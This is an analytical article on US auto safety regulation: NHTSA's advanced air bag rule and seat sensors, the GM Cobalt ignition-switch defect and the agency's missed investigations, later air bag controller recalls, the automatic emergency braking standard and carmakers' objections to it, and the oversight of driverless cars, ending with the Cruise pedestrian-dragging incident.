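NHTSA used the soft barrier to test the crash sensors. In that kind of crash the car slows gently at first, and NHTSA had found that some controllers fired only after a short driver had already hit the steering wheel. A late bag fails to protect such a driver and may injure her as it opens. NHTSA therefore ran the test with a dummy representing a small woman, who sits farthest forward. It reasoned that a bag that fires in time for her will fire in time for taller people.

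The agency also avoided tests that would push carmakers to fire bags in slower crashes. It had planned to test unbelted dummies at any speed up to the maximum, but set a minimum of 20 mph.

For the passenger side, carmakers could choose between suppression and low-risk deployment, or combine them. With suppression, sensors detect a child and the system turns the bag off. To test suppression, a laboratory puts child dummies in a range of child seats, some installed wrongly, and places unrestrained dummies on the vehicle seat in sitting, kneeling, standing and lying positions. To test low-risk deployment, the laboratory places a child dummy against the dashboard, fires the bag and checks that the forces on the dummy stay within the injury limits.

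Low-risk deployment usually depends on an inflator with two power levels. The controller uses low power in a mild crash and full power in a severe one. NHTSA described a gray zone between them, where the sensors can't reliably distinguish a mild crash from a severe one. The agency required the bag to be gentle at the power levels used in crashes up to 16 mph and started the unbelted crash test at 20 mph, which left the controller a 4 mph range in which to switch to full power.

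The rule also allowed a system that tracks a person's movement and turns the air bag off if they get too close to it. NHTSA did not yet have a test for such systems, so it set up a fast procedure for companies to propose one.

### Whether to test at 25 or 30 mph

The most bitter dispute was over the maximum speed for the unbelted crash test. Consumer groups wanted 30 mph, the speed used before 1997. Carmakers and their air bag suppliers wanted 25 mph, as did an insurance industry safety organisation and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. They feared that a 30 mph test would force companies to make the bags more powerful again.

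NHTSA had at first leaned toward starting with a 25 mph test and returning to 30 later. Its tests showed that most current cars could already pass at 30 with the average-man dummy, so it saw no general need for more powerful bags. A 30 mph crash involves 44 percent more energy than one at 25. The agency estimated that an extra 248 to 413 people could die each year if companies built bags that only just passed at 25.

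NHTSA nevertheless chose 25 mph, mainly because of the new dummy representing a small woman. The dummy's seat had to be all the way forward in the test, so at 30 mph the bag would have to inflate especially fast to protect her. If a carmaker used the gentle power level for her, it would have to make that level faster, and so more dangerous to a child against the dashboard. If it used full power, the car might pass the test, but the bag could hurt small women and children who had moved forward during braking. NHTSA thought engineers would eventually solve this, but could not predict when. It was especially unsure about sport utility vehicles, whose stiff frames stop abruptly, because it had run only four barrier tests of light trucks with the new dummy.

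The agency also doubted that companies would build bags that only just passed. They had not done so under the sled test, and they needed a reasonably powerful bag to score well in the government's 35 mph crash ratings, which used belted dummies. The agency resolved the uncertainty in favour of the people air bags had harmed most.

This was a sensible choice, even though it relied on carmakers to exceed the standard. Buyers could see the crash ratings, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to protect adults. No published rating covered a child against the dashboard, and carmakers had done little for children near the bag when no test required it. NHTSA also issued the limit as an interim decision and promised to collect more data. A coalition of consumer groups then asked for 30 mph for passenger cars only, which would have avoided the problem with stiff trucks, but the agency kept the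 limit at 25 mph.

### How the seat sensors classify a passenger

If a carmaker chooses suppression, the car needs an occupant classification system, which determines whether the passenger is a child or an adult. The simplest kind measures weight, using sensors in the seat frame or a fluid-filled pad under the cushion, and keeps the air bag off if the weight is below a threshold. According to a news report that NHTSA cited, Ford planned a threshold of 45 pounds for its 2001 Windstar minivan.

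A more elaborate system uses an array of small sensors across the cushion to measure the pattern of pressure. An adult's hips and thighs press on two broad areas, while the base of a child seat tends to press along hard, straight edges. The pattern can help distinguish a child seat from an adult of similar weight.

A small woman and a child in a child seat can register similar weights on a car seat's sensors. To use hypothetical figures, suppose a 35-pound child sits in a 20-pound child seat, and the belt pulls the seat down with another 30 pounds. The sensors register 85 pounds. A 110-pound woman who rests a fifth of her weight on her feet registers 88, and if she leans on the armrest, she may register less than the child.

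Belt tension therefore mattered. NHTSA had specified 30 pounds of force for tightening the belt over a child seat in the tests, and several companies asked for 15, the figure in the separate standard for child seats. The lower figure would make the test easier to pass. But a parent who kneels on a child seat to install it firmly can pull the belt very tight, and the system must work correctly then too.

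If the system classifies a child as an adult, it leaves the air bag on, and the bag may kill the child in a mild crash. If it classifies an adult as a child, the adult has no air bag in a severe crash. Adjusting the threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common. NHTSA's data suggested that children of six and under would lose no benefit if the bag were turned off, so the system should strongly favour turning it off for them. Small adults are the difficulty, and later investigations found that carmakers' systems did sometimes turn off their air bags by mistake. A warning light shows when the bag is off, but it helps only if the passenger notices it and knows what to do.

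The suppression tests finally checked whether an air bag would stay off when it should, but they were limited. NHTSA first proposed testing with any child seat made in the previous ten years, which meant hundreds of models, but settled on a short list. It had no suitable dummy for children aged seven to 12, who fall between the six-year-old and small-woman dummies and are the hardest to classify. Toyota and Mitsubishi complained that many sensing systems had trouble recognising the dummies. Carmakers could also test with live children and adults, because the car was stationary and the bag did not fire.

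NHTSA calculated that perfectly reliable suppression and low-risk deployment would have prevented 95 percent of the known air bag deaths in low-speed crashes, but admitted that it did not know how reliable the real systems would be. It had proposed softer wording for the warning label in cars with the new bags, but everyone who commented on the proposal objected, and NHTSA kept the strong warnings. Owners at special risk could still get manual switches until September 2012, to give the public time to gain confidence in the automatic systems.

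### The toll since 2000

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed deaths by 1 January 2008: 180 children, 91 drivers and 13 adult passengers. The number of confirmed child deaths had nearly doubled since spring 2000, partly because millions of cars with the old bags were still in use and partly because investigators had confirmed earlier cases. But new deaths had become rare, and NHTSA confirmed only two for 2007 and one for 2008. By January 2010, when it announced it would stop publishing regular counts, it put the total since 1990 at more than 290.

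The 2000 rule accounts for only a small part of this decline. Nearly 90 percent of the deaths happened in vehicles made before 1998, leaving only about 30 in all later ones, including those certified by sled test. Weaker bags and safer seating had removed most of the danger before carmakers began phasing in the new systems in late 2003. The rule probably prevented some of the remaining deaths, but there were so few that even a perfect system could not have produced a large drop.

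Air bags meanwhile saved many more people than they killed. Kahane estimates that they had saved 16,905 drivers and adult or teenage passengers by the end of 2004, when confirmed deaths from air bags were still below 270. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that they saved 2,790 people in 2017 alone. The agency had earlier forecast 3,200 a year, assuming that only two-thirds of people would wear belts, and about 2,400 at 85 percent belt use.

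## Air bags that did not fire

The front air bags in the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car that General Motors (GM) sold from the 2005 model year, worked only while the ignition switch was in the "run" position. If the switch slipped to "accessory" or "off", the engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bag system shut down. If the car then hit something while it was still moving, the bags might not fire, even if the crash sensors and inflators worked properly.

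### How a key disabled the air bags

The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring, a rough road or the driver's knee could move it. GM's engineers knew this before production began in 2002, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, which summarises what GM admitted in 2015. A prototype had failed the company's own specification, and the engineer in charge approved the switch anyway.

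General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a set of internal slides that GM gave Congress, describes a pattern of crashes in which the cars ran off the road or hit something small shortly before the main impact. The first jolt could turn the key and disable the air bags before the main impact. According to an order that NHTSA (2014) sent to GM, whether the air bags fired depended on when the switch moved relative to the start of the controller's crash-sensing algorithm. In a single sudden impact, such as a government barrier test, the algorithm would probably start before the key had time to turn, so a car with the bad switch could pass the test.

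In 2004 and 2005, drivers and journalists reported that GM cars' engines were cutting out on the road. GM decided this wasn't a safety problem and sent dealers a bulletin with advice for owners. It rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. In 2009, according to NHTSA (2014), a supplier told GM that the Cobalt's air bags wouldn't work unless the key was in "run". By the spring of 2012, GM's investigators, along with some supervisors and lawyers, knew that the ignition switch could disable the air bags and that people had died in crashes where this happened.

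GM was legally required to report the defect within five working days but took about 20 months. Some staff kept the internal inquiry outside the normal recall process while they worked out how to present the problem. GM's first report, on 7 February 2014, covered 619,122 vehicles. Later that month GM added several other models, bringing the total to 1,367,146, and by March the recall covered more than two million. GM paid a $35 million civil penalty, then the largest from a NHTSA recall investigation, and forfeited $900 million under an agreement that deferred criminal prosecution.

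### Between 15 and 124 deaths

GM linked 13 deaths to the switch when it announced the recall, and by September 2015 it acknowledged 15. A compensation fund that GM paid for but did not control accepted 124 of 473 death claims, according to the fund's final report (reproduced in Autoblog, 2015). Including injuries, the fund accepted 399 of 4,343 claims and offered $594.5 million.

To pay families quickly, the fund did no engineering analysis of whether the switch had failed in a particular crash or caused a particular death, so the figure of 124 isn't a count of people the switch killed. The fund also ignored any fault by the driver. The files for 92 of the 124 deaths contained clear evidence of factors such as speeding, alcohol or drugs, and 55 involved someone not wearing a seat belt.

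Working air bags would not have saved everyone. NHTSA estimates that air bags prevent 31 percent of deaths in purely frontal crashes, so if all 124 people died in such crashes with failed bags, working bags would have saved about 38 of them (124 × 0.31). The true number could be higher, because air bags help unbelted people more and because losing power steering may have caused some of the crashes. It could also be lower, because the fund did not establish that the switch had failed in each case. GM's figure of 15 is probably too low, but nobody has established the right one.

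### A state trooper found the link

In October 2006 a Cobalt ran off a road in Wisconsin and hit trees, killing two teenage girls. The air bags did not fire. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that a state trooper found the ignition in the "accessory" position. He then found GM's bulletin to dealers and five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts stalling, three of which mentioned a leg touching the key or key chain. He concluded that the key had turned before the crash and disabled the air bags.

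The trooper finished his report in February 2007, and GM had a copy that year. GM's later internal inquiry found no engineer investigating the switches who remembered reading it. NHTSA also had a copy. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that two people in the agency's defects office reviewed the trooper's report without noting the link. One of them, an air bag investigator, saw that the car's crash recorder had registered "accessory" but attributed the air bags' failure to the long delay between the first and final impacts.

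In April 2007, NHTSA's crash investigators completed their own report that listed a moving ignition switch among the possible causes. They said they had sent it to the defects office for review, but the office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed it.

### Why NHTSA did not investigate in 2007 or 2010

In September 2007 a member of NHTSA's staff proposed an investigation of front air bags that had failed to fire in Cobalts and in the Saturn Ion, a related GM car. The proposal cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel considered the proposal that November and rejected it without recording a reason.

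Staff later told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood the technology. Its members thought the air bags hadn't deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The mistake was understandable because, under the rule of 2000, carmakers were installing "advanced" air bags designed to stay off in some situations, such as when a sensor detected a child. Cars that leave the road can also hit brush or small trees, which may slow them too gently to require an air bag. But an unbelted driver in a severe frontal crash needs the bag more than anyone. GM said its controllers used speed, the severity and location of the impact, and the rate of deceleration, and did not mention seat belts.

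The investigators also assumed that the bags would still have power if the key moved. NHTSA published its own review, *Path Forward*, in June 2015. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes in its summary of the review that many other advanced air bag systems apparently did not lose power in this way. NHTSA admitted in the review that it had "discounted or not fully investigated" other explanations, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015).

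The panel also heard that the Cobalt and Ion had about the same rate of complaints about unfired air bags as similar cars. A senior NHTSA official still wanted the defects office to "jump on" the issue because of the reports of deaths. The office assigned the employee who had written the proposal to monitor the issue, but he left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 new complaints led another employee to reconsider the proposal. The air bag investigator updated his figures and found that the rate of complaints was falling, and the office did not pursue the matter further.

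NHTSA blamed both GM and itself. In 2014 it told the Senate that it had reviewed the available evidence several times but had not found enough to justify an investigation, and that GM had critical information that would have helped. According to Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015), *Path Forward* added that GM had given scant answers to questions about fatal crashes, sometimes claiming legal privilege, and that the agency had not challenged those answers.

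GM's silence explains some of the delay, but not NHTSA's decisions in 2007 and 2010 not to open a formal investigation. The concealment that prosecutors charged began in 2012. The trooper had worked out the cause five years earlier, partly from complaints in NHTSA's public database. NHTSA could have opened an investigation without knowing the cause, and the Center for Auto Safety pointed out that doing so would have warned the public and let the agency demand more information from GM.

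### Too few people and too high a threshold

In its reply to the auditors, NHTSA stressed how few people it had. Over ten years, eight complaint screeners, four early-warning analysts and 16 investigators had received 1,617,245 records, while 265 million vehicles were on the road. If the screeners and analysts had shared the records equally, each would have had to read about 57 every working day.

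In practice, one person checked every complaint first. He received about 330 a day in 2014 and spent roughly half his time on other work, so he judged each one in seconds. He passed about 10 percent to the other screeners. In the year or so before the recall, he passed on 27 of 926 complaints about the affected GM cars. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front air bags had failed to fire. The screeners who read them saw "no actionable trend" or "minimal hazard".

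But more staff alone would not have lowered the office's high threshold for opening an investigation. NHTSA's lawyers believed the agency could force a recall by proving that a fault was severe and either frequent or traceable to a root cause. The head of the screening division wanted all three before he would even propose an investigation. His staff therefore had to find the cause without records they could have demanded during an investigation, although the law also let them demand those records earlier.

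About 70 percent of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. One manager feared that the agency would lose credibility with carmakers if too many investigations ended without one. The high rate could reflect good judgement, but an office that investigated only the clearest cases and missed many others would also have a high rate. A lower rate would probably have been better, because a missed defect can kill people, while an unnecessary investigation takes up staff time and some of a company's money.

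NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It said it would bring crash investigators to panel meetings and look for faults in one system that could disable another. It also presented two staffing plans, one for 92 more people and the other for 380. The defects office grew from 41 people in 2015 to just over 90 by 2020. Progress was uneven at first. In February 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan for its investigators in response to an earlier audit but had not carried it out.

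### Looking for a bag that did nothing

People notice an air bag that fires needlessly far more readily than one that fails to fire, as with shocks from an ICD. A bag that stays folded looks the same whether the controller made an error or the crash was too mild to need it, and if the occupant dies, the crash seems enough to explain the death.

Investigators also have to find the real failures among many complaints about air bags that correctly did not fire. Suppose a popular car draws 100 complaints a year about unfired bags, nearly all from crashes in which the controller correctly did not fire them, and a defect adds ten more. A yearly count of 100 typically varies by about ten by chance, so a total of 110 would look normal. The comparison NHTSA relied on in 2007 could therefore miss a lethal defect, because a car with one can still draw about as many complaints as its rivals.

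A defective car's crashes may look ordinary, even in their details. NHTSA investigated a fatal crash in which an unbelted woman drove a 2008 Chevrolet Malibu off the road and hit a small bush, then a fixed object. The air bags did not fire. The Cobalt recall did not include the Malibu, but the sequence closely resembles the one in GM's slides.

#### What crash recorders add

An event data recorder, usually part of the air bag controller, stores a few seconds of data from before, during and after a crash. It can show what information the controller had and whether it was working. It can also help investigators spot a possible defect from fewer cases. Hardly anyone drives into a crash with the key in "accessory", so even a few such readings are suspicious. By 2009 NHTSA's crash investigators had looked at three fatal Cobalt crashes, from 2005, 2006 and 2009, in which the ignition was in that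 position and the air bags had not fired.

The recorder's reading is useful only to someone who knows what it means. The air bag investigator saw "accessory" in the Wisconsin data and did not realise that it meant the air bags were off. The data may also not show whether the key moved before the main impact or because of it. Somebody has to retrieve the data before the car is scrapped, and a fault that destroys the controller may destroy the record too.

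#### What early-warning reports add

A law passed in 2000 introduced quarterly "early warning" data from carmakers. For most problems, the data contain only totals, such as the number of warranty claims about steering. But carmakers must report every claim of death or injury individually, and must also submit field reports, in which the company or a repair shop describes a particular failure.

Early-warning data include deaths that the public doesn't report to NHTSA. From 2003 until the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected GM cars, only three of which mentioned a death. GM's early-warning submissions included about 2,000 reports of death or injury, about 90 of which involved at least one death. Many of these reports probably had nothing to do with the switch. But in 2011, when NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, the Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints,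 fourth for deaths and second for injuries.

The reports were much less useful for finding the cause. NHTSA had only 24 categories for vehicle faults, while a car may have more than 15,000 parts. GM put one employee's account of a knee turning off the engine in the "engine" category and another in "electrical", and it put the bulletin about the key in "steering". It classified one fatal Cobalt crash as involving none of the listed systems, although the trooper's report was attached. NHTSA's contractors made similar mistakes with complaints and put one about a Saturn's ignition in "headlights".

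The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that NHTSA had never used its power to inspect carmakers' records. The head of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system". One carmaker left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself. The agency ran several statistical tests on the data, but it had not worked out what the results would look like if no defect existed, so it couldn't tell a real signal from chance.

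In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's screening software could not read. Over the next two years, GM sent thirteen field reports that may have concerned the ignition switch. NHTSA's staff read only one of them before the recall, and did not notice the file problem until after the recall.

NHTSA drew on more kinds of evidence in a later case. In 2013 a private crash investigator alleged that seat sensors in the Chevrolet Impala could turn off the passenger's air bag just before a crash. NHTSA examined data from the air bag controller and seat sensor in one crash, along with photographs, medical records, complaints and national crash databases. It rejected the investigator's petition in 2020. FenderBender's *GM Air Bags Pass Safety Examination* (2020) reports that the Impala and similar GM cars had a slightly lower rate of unfired passenger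 bags in fatal crashes than comparable vehicles. The comparison makes a common fault less likely but could miss a rare one.

### A software fault found in 15 weeks

GM's next major air bag recall involved a fault in the controller's software. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 16V-651* (2016) traces the fault to a diagnostic routine called an "oscillation test", which the supplier, Delphi, had included in the program. The car's movements just before a crash could start the test by mistake. In rare cases the test then prevented the controller from firing the front air bags and the pretensioners that tighten the seat belts.

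The recall covered 3,640,162 vehicles in the United States and about 4.3 million worldwide, from the 2014 to 2017 model years. GM linked the fault to one death. Unlike a mechanical fault, which often affects only the worst-made parts, the programming error was in every one of these vehicles. The failure occurred only after an unusual sequence of movements, so standard crash tests, in which the car travels smoothly to the barrier, were unlikely to reveal it.

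GM found this problem much faster than it had found the switch defect. On 17 May 2016 someone flagged a crash through an internal reporting system, in which a 2014 Silverado pickup's air bag had allegedly not fired. GM opened an investigation in June and sent Delphi the data from the truck's crash recorder. It retrieved recordings from similar crashes in July and ran road tests in August. It decided on a recall on 31 August, 15 weeks after the first report, and notified NHTSA on 8 September.

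The recorders were probably the main reason for this speed. A handful of recordings showed engineers what the software had done, so they did not have to wait for thousands of complaints to reveal a pattern. GM also had a strong motive to act quickly, since it was a year into its agreement with prosecutors. But the company found the fault only after a crash, and by then it had been selling vehicles with the defective software for more than three years.

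Dealers installed new software that stopped the test from affecting the decision to fire. They replaced any controller that had already recorded a deployment. By April 2018, they had repaired 3,240,024 vehicles, or 89 percent, well above the usual rate for recalls, according to General Motors' *Recall Quarterly Report 16V-651* (2018). But some of the repairs had not worked, and in 2017 GM issued another recall for vehicles that might have left the dealer without the new software (General Motors, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 17V-437*). Owners couldn't have noticed that the new software was missing, because it behaves the same way as the old software except in the kind of crash that triggers the fault.

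### Controllers that failed during the crash

In some cars with controllers made by the supplier ZF-TRW, the crash itself could disable the air bags. Damage at the front of the car could send an electrical surge along the sensor wires and into a chip in the controller, a problem called electrical overstress. If the surge damaged the chip before the controller fired the air bags, they did not inflate. The risk from the same chip varied between models, depending on the car's wiring and how well the manufacturer had protected the circuit.

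Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States for this kind of fault in 2016, and Hyundai and Kia recalled about 1.1 million in 2018. NHTSA began investigating the Hyundai and Kia cars that year. In April 2019 it widened the investigation to about 12.3 million vehicles from six carmakers and said the fault might have contributed to as many as eight deaths. In January 2020 Toyota recalled about 2.9 million vehicles in the United States to install a filter between the wiring and the controller where necessary.

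This fault is hard to find in the field because the car gives no warning, and a damaged controller may not have saved any data. A surge can also depend on which wires are crushed and when, so a car model may pass its crash tests and still fail in a slightly different collision.

Recalls of sensing and control systems have continued. In 2022 GM recalled some vehicles whose air bag controllers were still in "manufacturing mode" and so would not fire the bags. RepairPal, a car repair website, reports that GM corrected all of them before delivery. In December 2023 Toyota recalled about a million American vehicles because a faulty seat sensor could keep the passenger's bag from firing. Two months later Honda recalled about 750,000 because a cracked seat sensor could fail to turn the bag off for a child.

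The largest air bag recall involved a different kind of failure. In inflators made by Takata, heat and humidity degraded the propellant. Even when the controller correctly fired the air bag, the inflator could burst and kill the driver with metal fragments. NHTSA (2020) put the number of recalled inflators in the United States at more than 60 million.

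## Automatic braking and driverless cars

An air bag controller acts once a crash has begun, when the driver can no longer prevent it. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to act earlier, while the driver might still brake or swerve, so some of the collisions it predicts would not have happened even without it.

### How a car decides to brake

A camera, a radar or both scan the road ahead. Software picks out vehicles and people, tracks them, and estimates how far away they are and how fast they are moving. It then calculates the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

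time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed.

According to the text of NHTSA's May 2024 rule, reproduced in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), the car first warns the driver as that time runs out. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes by itself, and if the driver brakes too gently, the car brakes harder.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph (22.2 metres per second) approaches a stationary one. At a distance of 111 metres, the time to collision is 5 seconds. Braking at 0.8 *g* stops the car in about 31 metres, and it travels another 7 metres if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure. The system must therefore start braking 38 metres away, or 1.7 seconds before impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a warning 3.2 seconds before impact.

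| Speed | Gap when braking must start | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11 metres | 1.0 seconds |
| 50 mph | 38 metres | 1.7 seconds |
| 62 mph | 57 metres | 2.1 seconds |

A driver who swerves hard, at 0.5 *g*, can move 2 metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds at any of these speeds. At 25 mph the system can wait to brake until the driver has almost no chance of swerving clear. At 50 mph it has to start braking 0.8 seconds before the last moment for a swerve, when the driver may be about to change lanes.

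### Crashes prevented before the rule

Carmakers adopted automatic emergency braking (AEB) widely before any standard required it. In 2016, 20 companies promised NHTSA and IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, that they would fit it to nearly all their vehicles. They met the last target in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The promise required only modest braking performance. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either test or by 5 mph in both.

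Even so, these systems prevent many crashes. IIHS estimated in 2020 that AEB halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front, and in 2022 that versions that detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. A much larger 2025 study by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, found 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes but only 9 percent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

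Automatic braking helps pedestrians least on unlit roads at night, where the 2022 IIHS study found no reduction in crashes. This matters because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA.

### What Standard 127 tests

In 2021 Congress ordered the government to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles, and NHTSA issued Standard 127 in May 2024. The text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the system to work between about 6 and 90 mph for vehicles ahead, and between 6 and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA tests it over a narrower range:

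| Obstacle | Test speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 6–50 mph, or 43–62 if a robot also presses the brake | Day |
| Car moving at 12 mph | 25–50 mph, or 43–62 with the robot | Day |
| Car ahead that starts braking | 31 or 50 mph, 12 to 40 metres behind | Day |
| Adult crossing the road | 6–37 mph | Day, and dark in one version |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 6–31 mph | Day |
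| Adult standing in the road | 6–34 mph | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 6–40 mph | Day and dark |

The car must not touch the target in any test run. It can't have a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, and it must warn the driver if it detects a fault or a blocked sensor. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers have another year.

Unlike the early air bag standard, No. 127 also tests whether the system brakes when it should not. The car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and then between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In each case, the system must not add 0.25 *g* or more to the driver's own braking.

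These two tests can detect only gross errors. If a car braked without cause once every 10,000 miles, the chance of it doing so over a distance as short as the test approach would be about one in 145,000, so it would almost certainly pass. The test conditions also exclude rain, fog, a low sun straight ahead, and any bridge or sign overhead. Radar can mistake a bridge for an obstacle, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for bridges.

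### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US trade group for carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports car maker. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) corrected some technical details but rejected the main requests.

The carmakers argued that hardly any car could pass. In NHTSA's 2023 research, only one model avoided the car ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and even that model failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the law lets it require better technology than companies already sell, and that this model cost less than the average new car. It also pointed to rapid progress. In IIHS tests at about 43 mph, the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10 percent to 56 percent between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

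Carmakers also wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven, since the ordinary brake standard allows several attempts. NHTSA answered that the brake standard gives human test drivers several tries to get the best from the brakes, while No. 127 uses a robot. That explains why the rules differ, but using a robot doesn't remove variation in what the sensors detect. A car that avoids the target 99 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of passing 50 runs in a row, and the standard doesn't limit the number of runs, so manufacturers will need a wide safety margin.

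Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph. NHTSA calculated that this would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death among pedestrians each year.

#### Would the rule cause more needless braking?

The carmakers' most important objection was that a ban on any contact would make cars brake earlier, and therefore unnecessarily more often, so the car behind might hit them. Toyota pointed out that no system can know what the driver ahead intends to do. In the Alliance's simulation of one child pedestrian test, the car had 0.35 seconds to respond, less time than a human driver following it would need to react.

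NHTSA called the objection speculative because the companies offered no figures for how much needless braking would increase. The agency had no figures either. It estimated the benefits by assuming that the rate of needless braking would stay the same, although it noted that benefits 17 to 21 times the cost left plenty of room for error. The companies were in a better position to measure the problem, since it occurs in their own cars, so their failure to supply data weakens their case.

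The Alliance compared needless braking to the dangers of early air bags, which NHTSA eventually addressed by changing the standard. NHTSA replied that the old standard had required bags that forceful, whereas No. 127 doesn't require cars to brake needlessly. But in the 1990s, NHTSA had denied that the old standard required such powerful bags in mild crashes. The comparison is closer than the agency admits, because companies get little credit under No. 127 for avoiding needless braking, just as they got none under the old test for protecting a child near the bag.

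NHTSA intends to deal with needless braking, which drivers readily notice and complain about, mainly through investigations and recalls. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. The following year, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. It also began investigating Hondas for the same problem, and by 2024 that inquiry covered about 3 million vehicles. Recalls can fix a model that brakes needlessly, but only after people have driven it for months or years.

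### A lawsuit and a proposed delay

The Alliance sued in January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. The new administration postponed the November 2024 amendments until 20 March 2025 (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2025). It also asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule. The court agreed in February 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

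On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. The legal deadline remains September 2029 until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests the decision is final. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The agency said the technology had improved less than it expected, and that in preliminary tests 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. It also asked for the data on needless braking that it had lacked in 2024.

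Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, pointed out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. But that figure includes systems that meet only the low standard of the voluntary promise, so it doesn't show that carmakers are ready. The stronger argument against delay is the number of people who could die because of it. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. If that is what each year's new vehicles would save over their lifetimes, a two-year delay could lead to more than 700 additional deaths, though fewer if many models meet the standard early.

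### Driverless cars need no federal approval

AEB takes over for a second or two, while a driverless car makes every decision on the trip. Yet no federal standard covers how well a car drives itself, so self-certification does not cover the driving software. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built its robotaxi service from ordinary cars that already met the standards, so it did not need NHTSA's permission to remove the driver.

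A company needs an exemption only if the vehicle itself doesn't meet a standard, for example because it has no mirrors or brake pedal. In 2020 NHTSA gave the first exemption for a driverless vehicle to Nuro, whose small delivery vehicle carried no people. The usual exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In June 2026 the government proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The change would remove one of the few reasons a company needs NHTSA's permission before it starts operating.

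States fill some of the gap because they control who may drive on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, and another state agency decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Texas, long one of the most permissive states, passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. A state can suspend a permit immediately, whereas NHTSA usually has to investigate and then press for a recall.

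### What companies have to report

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had one day to report a serious crash if the system had been on in the 30 seconds before impact. For fully automated vehicles, they also had to report minor crashes every month. Without these reports, the agency would have had to piece together information about individual crashes from complaints.

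NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies had five days to report a serious crash and no longer had to report minor ones with less than $1,000 of property damage. A crash involving driver assistance no longer had to be reported just because a car was towed away. These changes removed a lot of paperwork about minor damage, but they also made it harder to compare crash counts from before and after.

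Under the order, companies report crashes but not the miles they drove, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the data alone. A company with many reports may have dangerous cars or just a large fleet.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

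The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to move the car out of traffic after that kind of crash. This is often right after a minor bump, but here the car needed to stay still. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash.

Cruise estimated that the old software could have caused a collision with a similar risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 percent. Road testing on that scale would probably have missed the fault, but a test of how the car behaves with a person underneath it could have found the fault.

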